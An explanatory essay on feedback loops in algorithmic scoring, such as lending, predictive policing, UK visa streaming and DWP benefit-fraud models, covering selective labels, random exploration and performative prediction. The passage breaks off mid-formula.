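# Feedback loops, mutability and power in algorithmic systems

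## How a scoring system and the people it scores form a loop

Many organisations now use machine learning, software that finds patterns in past records, to produce scores. Banks score loan applicants on how likely they are to repay. Employers score job candidates, welfare agencies score claimants, police forces score neighbourhoods for the risk of crime, and online platforms score videos and articles on how likely a particular user is to click on them. A person or another program then acts on the score. For example, the bank approves the loan, the police send a patrol car to the neighbourhood, or the platform shows the user the video. Organisations use these models mostly because one model can score far more cases than any staff of loan officers could.

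In a feedback loop, a system's decisions affect the people or data that its later decisions depend on. For example, people who get loans go on to have different finances and records from people who don't, and the bank later trains its next model on those records. A scoring system can therefore change the people it measures, so we can't evaluate it only by how accurately it measures them.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes an algorithm that Austria's public employment service used to score job seekers on their prospects of finding work. It gave systematically lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. If less support means that fewer of them find work, the next batch of employment data will seem to justify the low scores. An audit of the scores on one day could not show whether this happened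 in Austria. Baumann criticises many fairness audits for examining a model's outputs at a single moment and so overlooking small biases that grow over repeated rounds.

### One loan, step by step

Naming the parts of a system makes it easier to see where a decision can feed back into it. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) names them using terms from dynamical systems theory, the branch of applied mathematics that studies how connected systems behave over time. Suppose a woman wants a loan to buy a delivery van.

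1. She applies. Plenty of other people who could use a loan don't, so the bank's applicants are only a sample of the population.
2. She has some actual ability to repay, written θ. This is the trait the bank cares about, and nobody can observe it directly.
3. The bank records features, x, such as her income and her credit score. They stand in for θ, imperfectly.
4. A model f turns the features into a prediction, ŷ = f(x), which here is the probability that she repays.
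5. The bank makes a decision, d. In the simplest automated case it approves the loan (d = 1) if ŷ reaches a threshold and refuses it (d = 0) otherwise.
6. If she gets the loan, she repays it or defaults. This is the outcome, y. It too is only a stand-in for θ, because a sound borrower can fall ill and default.
7. The bank adds the pair (x, y) to its data, and from time to time it fits a new f to the enlarged set.

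Up to the outcome, the process runs in one direction, which engineers call an open loop. Retraining does not necessarily close the loop. If a bank somehow learned how every applicant would have repaid, including those it rejected, its data would grow and its model would change, but neither would depend on its decisions. Pagan and colleagues classify this case as an open loop with memory.

The loop closes when d changes something that the next round uses. In the van example, this can happen in several ways at once. If the bank approves the loan, she may earn more, her credit score will change, and the bank will get a repayment record it would otherwise lack. Her cousin may also apply after hearing how it went.

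### Five places where a decision can feed back

Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops by the component that the decision affects, and they match each type with the kind of bias it can worsen or reduce. Lending has an example of every one:

| What the decision changes | Lending example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the sample (sampling loop) | After many refusals, members of a group stop applying | Representation bias |
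| The person (individual loop) | A loan changes the borrower's real ability to repay | Historical bias |
| The features (feature loop) | Repaying raises the borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it | Measurement bias |
| The outcome (outcome loop) | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement bias |
| The model's data (model loop) | The bank sees repayment only for people it approved | Representation bias |

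The names of the biases come from *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019). Representation bias arises when developers define and sample the population that a model will learn from in a way that underrepresents or omits some part of it. Measurement bias arises when developers choose features and outcomes, which are often proxies for something else. COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts, uses arrests as a proxy for crime. Arrests are a poor proxy if police are much more likely to arrest members of some groups for certain offences.

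Unlike the other biases, historical bias can occur when the data is perfectly accurate. It arises when the world as it is conflicts with the values or aims a model should carry forward. If a bank refused someone a loan years ago because of bad luck, and she is poorer today as a result, a model that now scores her as a worse risk is right. Better measurement won't remove this bias, so it matters whether a loop has changed the person or only the data about them.

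In practice, a change in people's real qualifications is easy to confuse with a change in their record. A credit score might rise because a borrower has become better able to carry debt, or because the scoring formula rewards simply having received a loan. The same ambiguity appears in research on people who adapt to a score to get a better decision. Pagan and colleagues call these loops "adversarial", without implying malice, and observe that many papers describe a change in real qualifications when the researchers mean only a change in the record.

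The feature loop and the outcome loop are also similar but differ in timing. In the feature loop, a credit score changes after the borrower has repaid or defaulted. In the outcome loop, a high interest rate has its effect earlier, by making the repayments harder to meet, so it can help cause the default that the model predicted. The loop then closes only if the bank reuses that default, for instance as training data. Researchers often discuss such cases as performative prediction, a general term for prediction in which using the model changes the data or outcomes it predicts. All five types of loop can fall under it.

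Sampling loops are the easiest to miss, because people who stop using a system also stop appearing in its data. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that understand native speakers better than non-native ones. Frustrated non-native speakers give up, the company's new recordings come mostly from native speakers, and the next model may understand non-native speakers even less well.

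*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop in lending, with 12,000 men and 12,000 women whose starting circumstances come from a public income dataset. Members of the richer group applied more often, and each approval made further applications from the same group more likely, by an amount that faded with time. The researchers trained a lender to earn profits while approving creditworthy men and women at equal rates. It managed this early on, and the gap in approval rates fell to 0.01. But fewer and fewer women applied, so the share of all women who received a loan in a given period peaked early at roughly 5 to 7% and then fell to 1.8%, while the men's share kept rising.

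The researchers built the link between approvals and applications into the simulation, so the 1.8% is not an estimate for any real credit market. The simulation is useful for the mechanism it shows. Palit and colleagues also note in passing that once a group has stopped applying, two lending policies could have quite different effects on its wealth and still leave the lender with identical data, so the lender could not distinguish the policies by analyzing its own files.

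The classification's designers checked it against 27 papers on feedback in machine-learned decisions and could place every example. This is a reasonable test of coverage for the fairness literature, where they mostly searched, but a weaker one for other fields. They also acknowledge that some categories could be divided further. Other researchers have found the classification usable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, repeats the five types but lists strategic behaviour by the people affected as a separate type. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of remedies for systems that choose content for users, adopts the five types but concentrates on the model loop so that the remedies can be compared. This focus is sensible, but a remedy that works on the model's data may not help a user whose tastes the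 system has already changed.

### Reinforcing, balancing and stable loops

A reinforcing loop enlarges a difference, and a balancing loop shrinks it. Engineers call these "positive" and "negative" feedback, which confuses people who take the words to mean "good" and "bad". For example, Pagan and colleagues cite a survey that describes a "negative" loop in which prison reduces people's access to finance and so leads to more reoffending, but engineers would call that loop positive. Either kind can be good or bad, since a reinforcing loop can spread an advantage that everyone welcomes and a balancing loop can undo one.

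A little arithmetic shows how the two behave. Suppose the approval rates of two groups differ by 10 percentage points, and each round of decisions adds c times the current gap:

new gap = old gap + c × old gap

With c = 0.1 the loop is reinforcing, and the gap grows without limit (10, 11, 12.1, ...). With c = −0.5 the loop is balancing, and the gap shrinks towards zero (10, 5, 2.5, ...). A balancing loop can also be unstable. With c = −2.5 the loop is still balancing because every correction pushes against the gap, but the corrections overshoot and the gap swings ever wider (10, −15, 22.5, ...).

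Something similar could happen in a hospital. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that flag patients likely to need readmission, so that staff can give them extra follow-up care and prevent it. If the hospital retrains its model on those good results without recording who received the care, the model may rate such patients as low-risk, and they may then lose the extra care and be readmitted.

A reinforcing loop may still settle down. Nothing in the formula above stops the gap from growing, but a real gap in approval rates can't exceed 100 points, and a group of applicants can't shrink below zero. Such limits stop the growth, and the system then rests at a stable point, meaning a state that it approaches and stays near. Engineers rely on these limits when they deliberately build reinforcing loops into signal amplifiers. Stability is a technical property and doesn't imply fairness, since a lender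 that has lost nearly all its applicants from one group may be very stable. Pagan and colleagues therefore put less weight on a loop's label than on where the whole system ends up and whether anyone would want it there.

### One platform, five different results

To compare the loops, Pagan and colleagues simulated each one separately on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users and a single item, say a video. Each user's true interest in the video is a number between 0 and 1. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a number into a probability, predicts that interest from one feature, the share of relevant recommendations the user has clicked on in the past. The platform recommends the video if the prediction is above 0.5, observes whether the user clicks, adds the result to its data and retrains the model. In four of the five runs, users in group 1 have an average interest of 0.7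 and users in group 2 an average of 0.3. The model never receives group membership as an input.

In the sampling run, a user who gets no recommendation leaves and a newcomer takes the vacant place. The run assumes that people join places where people like them already are, so the newcomer is more likely to come from group 1 as that group's share of the platform grows. Group 2 starts with 504 of the 1,000 users, falls to 89 after 10,000 steps, and stays at that level. Since users leave only when they get no recommendation, the decline presumably stops once the model recommends the video to nearly everyone who remains. Those 89 are also unusual members of their group, because only the keen ones stay. It is hard to call this loop reinforcing, because group 2 had no shortage of members at the start for the loop to worsen.

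In the individual run, a user's interest in the video rises when the system recommends it and falls when it doesn't. Interests that start above 0.5 drift up and those that start below it drift down, so users polarise. Because group 1 began with more interest on average, the gap between the groups also grows. This time the data describe the difference correctly, because the users themselves have changed.

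The feature run ends differently. Here both groups have the same average interest, 0.5, but the records understate group 2's interest by 0.2 on average. As users respond to what they see, the feedback loop adds accurate information that gradually outweighs the faulty records, and after 50,000 steps the measurement bias has almost disappeared.

In the model run, the platform starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone and learns only from users to whom it has recommended the video. Its errors vanish quickly for group 1 but last far longer for group 2. The errors for group 2 fade only because a few members happen to have records above 0.5, so they get the recommendation and the model can learn from them.

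In the outcome run, a recommendation makes a click 20% more likely and the lack of one makes it 20% less likely, while true interest stays the same. The model starts unbiased, but after about 10,000 steps it overestimates group 1's interest by roughly 0.2 and underestimates group 2's by the same amount. It has become good at predicting clicks, which the platform's own recommendations influence, and worse at predicting interest. An engineer who checked the model only against clicks would not detect this bias.

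These results come from simulated users and depend heavily on conditions that the researchers chose. Interests polarise in the individual run partly because the simulation assumes that people lose interest in whatever the platform doesn't show them. The feature loop removes bias because clicks in that run accurately reflect interest, and the outcome run shows how easily they might not. The figure of 89 users is therefore not a forecast. The runs do show that loops differ in effect. Much the same recommender can drive out a group, polarise interests or correct a false record, depending on where its decisions feed back, so one can infer very little from the mere fact that a system has a feedback loop. Real systems also mix the types, and lending can have all five at once. Pagan and colleagues expect such mixtures to behave in more complicated ways, but their runs test only one loop at a time.

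### Mutability and the four linked ideas

How hard it is to get out of a loop depends partly on which features the model uses. A person can change a mutable feature, such as income, though this takes time and effort or money, but can't change an immutable one, such as a past conviction. Age also counts as immutable because people can't control how it changes.

A feature that is mutable in principle can be impossible to change in practice. An obvious way to raise a credit score is to take out a loan and repay it, but a lender has to approve the loan first, so this route is closed to the people who most need a better score. This limits recourse, a person's ability to turn a refusal into an approval by changing mutable features. A model can also produce a loop without using mutable features. A bank that scored people on age alone would still learn about repayment only from the age groups it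 approved, and people in the age groups it refused might stop applying.

The idea of studying mutability, bias, feedback loops and power together comes from *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019), which argues that any study of whether people can still direct their own lives among such systems should cover all four. The loan example shows why this is plausible. Bias affects where a person starts, the loop carries the effect forward, mutability determines whether she can do anything about it, and power determines whether she has to adapt to the bank's model or can get the bank to change it. Rakova and Chowdhury use the term "algorithmic determinism" for the danger, roughly, that a system's record of who someone has been comes to determine who that person can become. They focus on recommender systems and propose a measure called barrier-to-exit,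 a proxy for the effort a user must make before the system registers a change in preferences. Their argument is theoretical, and "determinism" is a strong word for the effect of loops in general, since one of the five simulated loops wore away a false record instead of making it permanent.

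## Decisions that select their own data

In the model loop, a bank sees repayment only for the people it approved. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that employers also get feedback only on the people they hired, and that data on reoffending covers only prisoners who were released. The resulting loop can form without any change in people's finances or behaviour.

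Selective labels prevent some mistakes from being corrected. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 80%, and its model gives recent immigrants 70% when the true figure is 90%. The bank refuses them all, so it never sees the repayments that would show its estimate is too low. If the model instead gives 90% to a group whose true figure is 70%, the bank makes the loans, sees the defaults and lowers its estimate. A lender therefore tends to correct estimates that are too high but not those that are too low. Testing the model on past loans won't reveal the problem, because the test data leaves out the same people.

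Gaps in police data are harder to see than gaps in a bank's records. A refused applicant leaves a blank that an analyst can notice, but a street that no patrol visited shows few incidents, just like a street with little crime. PredPol, a program that several US police forces have used to choose where to patrol, borrows its mathematics from the study of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites an explanation of why this works better for earthquakes: "you have seismographs everywhere". Police officers can watch only a few places at a time, and the program sends them each day to where they recorded the most crime before.

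### Two areas and an urn

Ensign and colleagues study this loop in about the simplest setting possible. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each past incident, red for A and black for B. Every day goes as follows:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area that matches its colour.
2. The officer discovers an incident there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
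3. If there was an incident, the officer adds a ball of the same colour to the urn.

The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of the crime and the chance that A gets today's patrol. The model makes favorable assumptions about the police. Officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go and aren't prejudiced about whom to stop. The only fault is that they can't find crime in places they don't patrol.

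Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate. We would like the patrols to end up split evenly, but they usually don't. If the urn starts with a red and b black balls, A's long-run share of patrols, x, is a random draw from what statisticians call a beta distribution, with density proportional to

x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1)

With one ball of each colour, both exponents are zero and the density is flat, so every split is equally likely. A ends up with more than 75% of the patrols a quarter of the time, and so does B, so half the time one of two identical areas gets over three quarters of the policing. This happens because the first discovery leaves the urn with two balls against one, which makes a second discovery in the same area more likely. As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the proportions less, and the split settles at a value determined largely by chance in the early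 draws.

A longer starting record reduces the role of chance, but it also keeps the outcome close to the starting proportions. In the police data from Oakland, California, that Ensign and colleagues use, the area with the most recorded incidents had 609 and the next had 379. If the two areas had equal crime rates, an urn with those starting numbers would settle close to 62% for the first area. An existing bias in the records wouldn't grow in this case, but no amount of new data would remove it.

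The result is more extreme if the rates differ. If a patrol discovers an incident 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, a fair split would give B 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%, but Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn ends up sending every patrol to B. This happens however small the difference in rates, because the two colours grow like savings accounts with different interest rates, where the account with the higher rate eventually holds nearly all the money.

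But "eventually" can be a very long time. In this example, the ratio of black balls to red grows only as the tenth root of the number of red balls. If early luck favours neither area, the officer would have to record roughly 35 billion incidents before B got even 90% of the patrols. A police chief whose districts differ by one percentage point should therefore worry less about the theorem than about the randomness in the equal case.

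Convergence is faster when the areas differ more and when older incidents are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing every round, because PredPol trains only on incidents from the last 180 days. They used estimated drug-use rates for the two Oakland areas, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending all patrols to the first area, which had 56.7% of the pair's estimated drug use.

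### What residents' reports change, and how to correct the data

Residents also call the police, and their calls arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose the system weights reported and discovered incidents equally, and residents report crime at its true rate. The equation that Ensign and colleagues derive for this case then gives B a long-run share of 53.6% in the 10% and 11% example, against an ideal 52.4%. The first of the two Oakland areas would get about 60%, against an ideal 56.7%. On these numbers, accurate reports remove most of the distortion, though, as Ensign and colleagues stress, reports can't remove it entirely.

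Reports are often inaccurate, though, and unevenly so. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá, by Akpinar and colleagues, that used only crimes reported by victims. Districts where victims reported less got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had. The simulation included no feedback from patrols, so the bias came entirely from differences in victim reporting.

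Ensign and colleagues propose a correction for discovered incidents. When an officer finds an incident, the correction draws a second ball from the urn and adds the new ball only if the second differs in colour from the first. The data therefore exclude 90% of the incidents discovered in an area with 90% of the patrols, but only 10% of those discovered in the area with the other 10%.

Suppose an officer makes 1,000 patrols, 900 in area A and 100 in area B, and the crime rate is 10% in both. The officer finds 90 incidents in A and 10 in B, so in the raw records A appears to have nine times as much crime. After the correction, the system keeps 9 of A's 90 incidents and 9 of B's 10, and the areas correctly appear equal.

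Throwing away 82 of 100 records is wasteful. The paper also mentions keeping them all and weighting each in inverse proportion to the patrol rate, as survey statisticians do with groups they have sampled at different rates. A's 90 incidents then count as 90/0.9 = 100 and B's 10 as 10/0.1 = 100. Neither method adds information about B, whose estimate still rests on only ten discoveries.

If the data also includes residents' reports, only the discovered incidents should go through the filter, since patrols didn't produce the reports. The system has to give full weight to reports from the area without an officer. With these changes, the urn settles on the true ratio.

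The correction changes a program's input data, so a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on a version of PredPol in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the correction, the split of patrols varied wildly from run to run and didn't approach the true crime ratio. The corrected split still varied a lot, but it fluctuated around the right value.

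The correction works only if the force knows how likely each area was to get a patrol. Every area must also get some patrols, because weighting cannot correct for an area with no records. Finally, officers must be equally good at finding crime everywhere. If they search people more aggressively in A than in B, an hour of patrol produces more records in A, and the correction leaves that bias in place. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy might fail once recorded incidents no longer track true crime rates.

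### Evidence from Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

The work that started this debate was a simulation of Oakland by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). As Ensign and colleagues summarise it, Lum and Isaac gave PredPol's algorithm the city's past drug-crime records and compared its choices with a synthetic population of likely drug users, which they built from public health surveys. The algorithm estimates the crime rate in area r on day t as

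λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the area's baseline and each past incident, at time tᵢ, adds a temporary boost. θ sets the size of the boost and ω how fast it fades. When new discoveries went back into the data, the program kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods and its predictions moved away from the survey-based estimates of drug use. According to Semsar and colleagues, these were mostly minority and low-income neighbourhoods.

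Drug crime is close to a worst case for this kind of system, because police have to find most of it themselves. The main reply to Lum and Isaac came from people who had run PredPol's algorithm in a real city, targeting burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles instead. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map came at random from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers didn't know which.

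The ethnic make-up of the people arrested hardly differed between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. If the algorithm had no effect on it, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 70% of the time. Arrests inside the target boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but its boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same as in the analysts' boxes in two divisions and lower in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

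The trial is good evidence only on whether replacing an analyst with an algorithm for a day caused a sizeable shift in who got arrested. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it couldn't show whether arrests were fair in the first place, since the analysts and the algorithm might have been equally biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

The trial's design has two further drawbacks for studying feedback loops. The algorithm used reported crimes as its inputs, so the trial largely lacked the part of the loop that causes the damage in the urn model. The trial also switched at random between the algorithm and an analyst from day to day. If Monday's patrols by algorithm had distorted the crime records, Tuesday's analyst would have worked from the same records, and comparing the two days would not have revealed the distortion. Semsar and colleagues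 similarly object that the trial didn't examine where police ended up after long use. The trial and the Oakland simulation therefore contradict each other much less than people on either side tend to suggest.

R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that several people who wrote the 2015 paper on the crime results from Los Angeles had a financial stake in PredPol. Brantingham and Mohler co-wrote both that paper and the one on arrests. Randomisation and blinding the officers make it hard to bias a result like this one, but a conflict of interest could still affect which question researchers choose to study.

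The disagreement is partly about which incidents go into the data. Brantingham and colleagues write that most such systems rely on crimes that the public reports, and that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or crimes that police can choose whether to pursue. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, however, describes PredPol's dataset as including discovered incidents. Anyone assessing a particular police force would first want to know which kinds of incidents its data includes.

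Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, using the city's crime records from 2018 and 2019, to compare the algorithm with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers to places with many past crimes. Both methods drifted as the crimes they discovered were added to their data. Over the 300 days, predictive policing was on average fairer and more accurate, but its bias grew faster, so the ranking might reverse in a longer simulation. In some cases the drift was towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. This fits the urn model, in which the loop amplifies any imbalance in the records and the geography, whichever group it affects.

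The same paper reviews a dispute about whether the data or the model is responsible. In 2022 Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm on synthetic crimes scattered at random, and clear hot spots formed within 48 simulated days. They attributed this to the model's theory of crime, but the hot spots disappeared when they cut off the feedback. Semsar and colleagues also reply that only ten areas got any police, so the shortage of officers might have caused concentration under any ranking. The experiment without feedback seems the most informative part, since it changed only whether discovered crimes were added back to the data.

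The runaway loop is well established in mathematics and in simulation, but nobody appears to have measured it in a working police force. A test would have to assign whole districts to one method for a long time and measure crime in some way that doesn't depend on patrols, such as victim surveys. The closest field evidence is an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, cited in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026). The investigation found that predictions were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. We can't tell from this finding how much of the disparity a loop created and how much was already in the first batch of data.

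Some police departments in the United States have dropped predictive policing, and some cities have restricted it by law. Stricter tests have also found smaller benefits. R Street describes a randomised evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no meaningful drop in property crime. But Baltimore's police have used such tools since about 2018, and *Negotiating Risk Boundaries* lists a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police, in England, among its deployed examples.

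### Visas and benefit reviews in the UK

Government offices can create the same loop when they process applications. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a "streaming" tool that sorted visa applications into green, amber and red risk levels, partly by nationality. Red applications got more scrutiny, and past refusals counted towards a nationality's risk rating. A nationality with many refusals therefore got more red ratings, which made further refusals more likely. The Home Office withdrew the tool in 2020 after a legal challenge.

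The visa tool was designed to feed refusals back into its ratings, so the loop is documented in this case, although its size isn't. It is worse than the bank's problem in one respect, because a bank learns from repayments, which are facts about borrowers, while the visa tool used refusals, which are the Home Office's own decisions. A refusal that rested on an unfair rating therefore counted as evidence for that rating.

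A more recent case concerns Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Targeted Case Reviews to check whether claimants are getting the right amount. In a written answer from December 2024, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024), a minister said the department didn't use algorithmic risk scores to choose these cases. By November 2026 it was testing a model to choose them, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

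In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The government replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department doesn't use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the test, because a review isn't a fraud investigation, even if it can lead to one. The reply gave no figures by group.

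Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that officials told MPs that the planned system would learn from historical cases. This could create a feedback loop if the model selects claims for review and the department trains the next version on the results, because the department would then learn most about the kinds of claim it already suspects. There is no public evidence that it retrains the model in this way.

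It would also probably differ from both the urn and the bank. The urn goes wrong because it counts discoveries without dividing them by patrols. A model that learns the *rate* of errors among reviewed claims avoids this mistake, provided that it doesn't treat unreviewed claims as correct. Unlike a bank, which never tests its unfair suspicions, a benefits office tests them constantly. If it reviews a group too often, the reviews will keep finding nothing wrong. But it never checks the claims it wrongly trusts, so those mistakes go undetected. This is less bad for the people under suspicion, but only if reviewers judge each claim on its merits and someone acts on the results.

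DWP's older model illustrates both points. Since 2022 it has scored requests for advances, which are loans that tide new claimants over until their first payment, and caseworkers review the requests it rates as high-risk. According to the department's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model is trained on the outcomes of past requests. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model flagged people in some older age groups more often than those aged 35 to 44, although caseworkers were less likely to find fraud in those cases. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, and the share of flagged requests that were rejected was the same for both groups.

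DWP treated both results as signs that the model needed retraining. The finding on age is stronger, because we would expect roughly equal rejection rates if the model's flags were equally accurate for both groups. Neither finding shows that a feedback loop caused the disparity. The department noticed the problem because it had checked people who turned out to be honest, and who bore the burden of being checked.

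### Random checks, and who pays for them

The direct remedy for selective labels is to make some decisions at random and learn from the results, which computer scientists call exploration. A lender can approve a few applicants below its cut-off, and a benefits office or tax authority can audit a few cases that look fine.

Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people a year and picks 100 of them at random for loans of £5,000. If 80 repay, the bank has lost at most £100,000, and it now knows that 80% of the people it refuses would repay, give or take 8 percentage points. It could save money by choosing only from people just below the cut-off. This would catch the mistake about immigrants in the earlier example, whom the model scored at 70% when the cut-off was 80%, but the bank would learn nothing about people whom the model scored at 20%.

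DWP has used random checks for years to measure its own errors. For the year to March 2025, it drew a random sample of around 12,900 claims, 0.05% of all claims for the benefits it measured that year, according to *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*. Staff then contacted the claimants and asked for evidence. The latest estimate for Universal Credit is that overpayments came to 8.5% of spending in 2025–26, down from 9.7% the year before, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Because DWP picks the claims at random, the estimate covers claimants whom no model would have flagged.

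A random sample also provides a benchmark for a model. Staff who review advances get a mixture of high-risk requests and randomly chosen ones, and are not told which are which or that a model made the referral. In 2024–25 the model was about three times as good as random selection at identifying fraud risk. Keeping the mixture blind is a good design because a caseworker who saw a "high risk" label might look harder for reasons to refuse.

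However, DWP's record gives the ratio without the underlying rates, so it doesn't show how many of the people flagged were honest. If 2% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, a model three times as good would be right about 6 of every 100 people it flagged, and the other 94 would be honest. The savings are also small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, the department's most senior official puts them at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests (Schofield, 2025). Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculates that the rejections amount to less than 0.2% of advances, and reports that DWP did not clarify whether the savings exceeded the cost.

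Schofield's letter also states that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances. It infers the amount from wider statistics, and its estimate for 2024–25 ranges from £0 to £60 million. That range is so wide that it is hard to tell whether the model catches most of the fraud or very little of it. The random group could help narrow the range if the group is large enough.

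Exploration burdens different people in different systems. In lending, the bank bears most of the losses on bad loans, and the people it picks get loans they would otherwise have been refused, though those who default end up with a debt and a worse credit record. In benefits and policing, people selected at random are checked, and they gain nothing if all is in order. Honest applicants whom the advances model flags wait a median of one extra day. That delay matters because people ask for advances when they can't cover their bills.

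A full review can do far more harm. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol with a history of suicidal thoughts, whose claim DWP reviewed repeatedly over two years. The distress of the first review led her to attempt suicide. The department began another less than three months after the first ended, although it is supposed to wait at least six months. Nothing in the report suggests that a model selected her, but her case shows why an agency can't treat reviews as a harmless source of training data, whether it selects claimants at random or with an algorithm.

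Some of the harm from random checks is avoidable. An agency can keep its random sample small, exempt people for whom a review would be dangerous, and enforce a minimum gap between reviews, though it will know less about the people it exempts. Doing without random checks also harms people, because those whom a model has misjudged never get the chance to prove it wrong. These people are harder to count than defaulted loans or delayed payments, so an organisation that looks only at its own accounts will probably explore too little.

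## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

A bank that approves a few applicants at random learns how people it would otherwise refuse repay their loans, but not how its borrowers would have done at a lower interest rate. Random approval therefore can't correct an outcome loop, in which a high rate helps cause the default that the bank's model predicted.

Economists worried that predictions could change their own outcomes long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey titled *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a partial answer. Suppose a newspaper forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and some voters react to the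 forecast. If the result varies with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still come true after the newspaper publishes it. Their argument doesn't show that this result would be good, or that anyone could find the right forecast in practice.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person. Their theory rests on four definitions:

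- The **distribution map**, D, links each model to the population that its use would produce. If a bank uses model m, then D(m) is the resulting mix of features and outcomes among the people it scores.
- The **performative risk** of m is its average error on that population: PR(m) = E[loss(z; m)], where each person z comes from D(m).
- A model m is **stable** if no other model has a smaller average error on D(m). A bank that retrains a stable model on the data it produced will get the same model back.
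- A model is **optimal** if it has the lowest performative risk of all, where we test each model on the population it would itself produce.

A small example shows how the last two can differ. A bank predicts that a group of similar borrowers will default with probability p, and it charges them more interest the higher p is. Suppose that, as a result,

true default risk = 0.36 + 0.4p

The bank starts with records of loans made at its lowest rate, where 36% of borrowers defaulted. It therefore predicts 0.36 and raises the rate, and 50.4% default. It retrains, predicts 0.504, raises the rate again, and 56.2% default. The predictions climb in smaller and smaller steps until they settle at 0.60. At that point 60% of borrowers default, so the model is accurate and stable.

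We can compare models by their squared loss, which is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, averaged over all borrowers. A default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0.

| Prediction p | Share who default | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.360 |
| 0.36 | 50.4% | 0.271 |
| 0.60 (stable) | 60% | 0.240 |
| 0.80 (optimal) | 68% | 0.232 |
| 1.00 | 76% | 0.240 |

The optimal prediction is 0.80, even though it is wrong by 12 percentage points. Its loss is lower because it causes more borrowers to default, and a group in which 68% default is easier to predict than one in which 60% do. The prediction of 0 has the highest loss in the table and the fewest defaults. No bank would want to set interest rates this way, since squared loss doesn't measure what a default costs the bank or the borrower. But developers routinely choose models by accuracy measures like it.

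Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing the loss learning and steering. Learning fits the current population better, and steering moves the population to where prediction is easier. If the bank tested the prediction of 0.80 on its current borrowers, 60% of whom default, the loss would rise from 0.240 to 0.280. Once the higher rate has had its effect, steering lowers the loss by 0.048, to 0.232. A bank that only retrains will therefore never arrive at 0.80, but one that tries many models on real customers and keeps the most accurate might, even if nobody intends to raise defaults.

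Steering doesn't always hurt people. For a safer group whose true risk is 0.10 + 0.4p, where p is the predicted risk, retraining settles at a prediction of about 0.17, but predicting 0 gives the lowest loss and cuts defaults to 10%. Steering lowers loss by making outcomes more certain, which in this example would make the risky group worse off and the safe group better off.

### When retraining settles down

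Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

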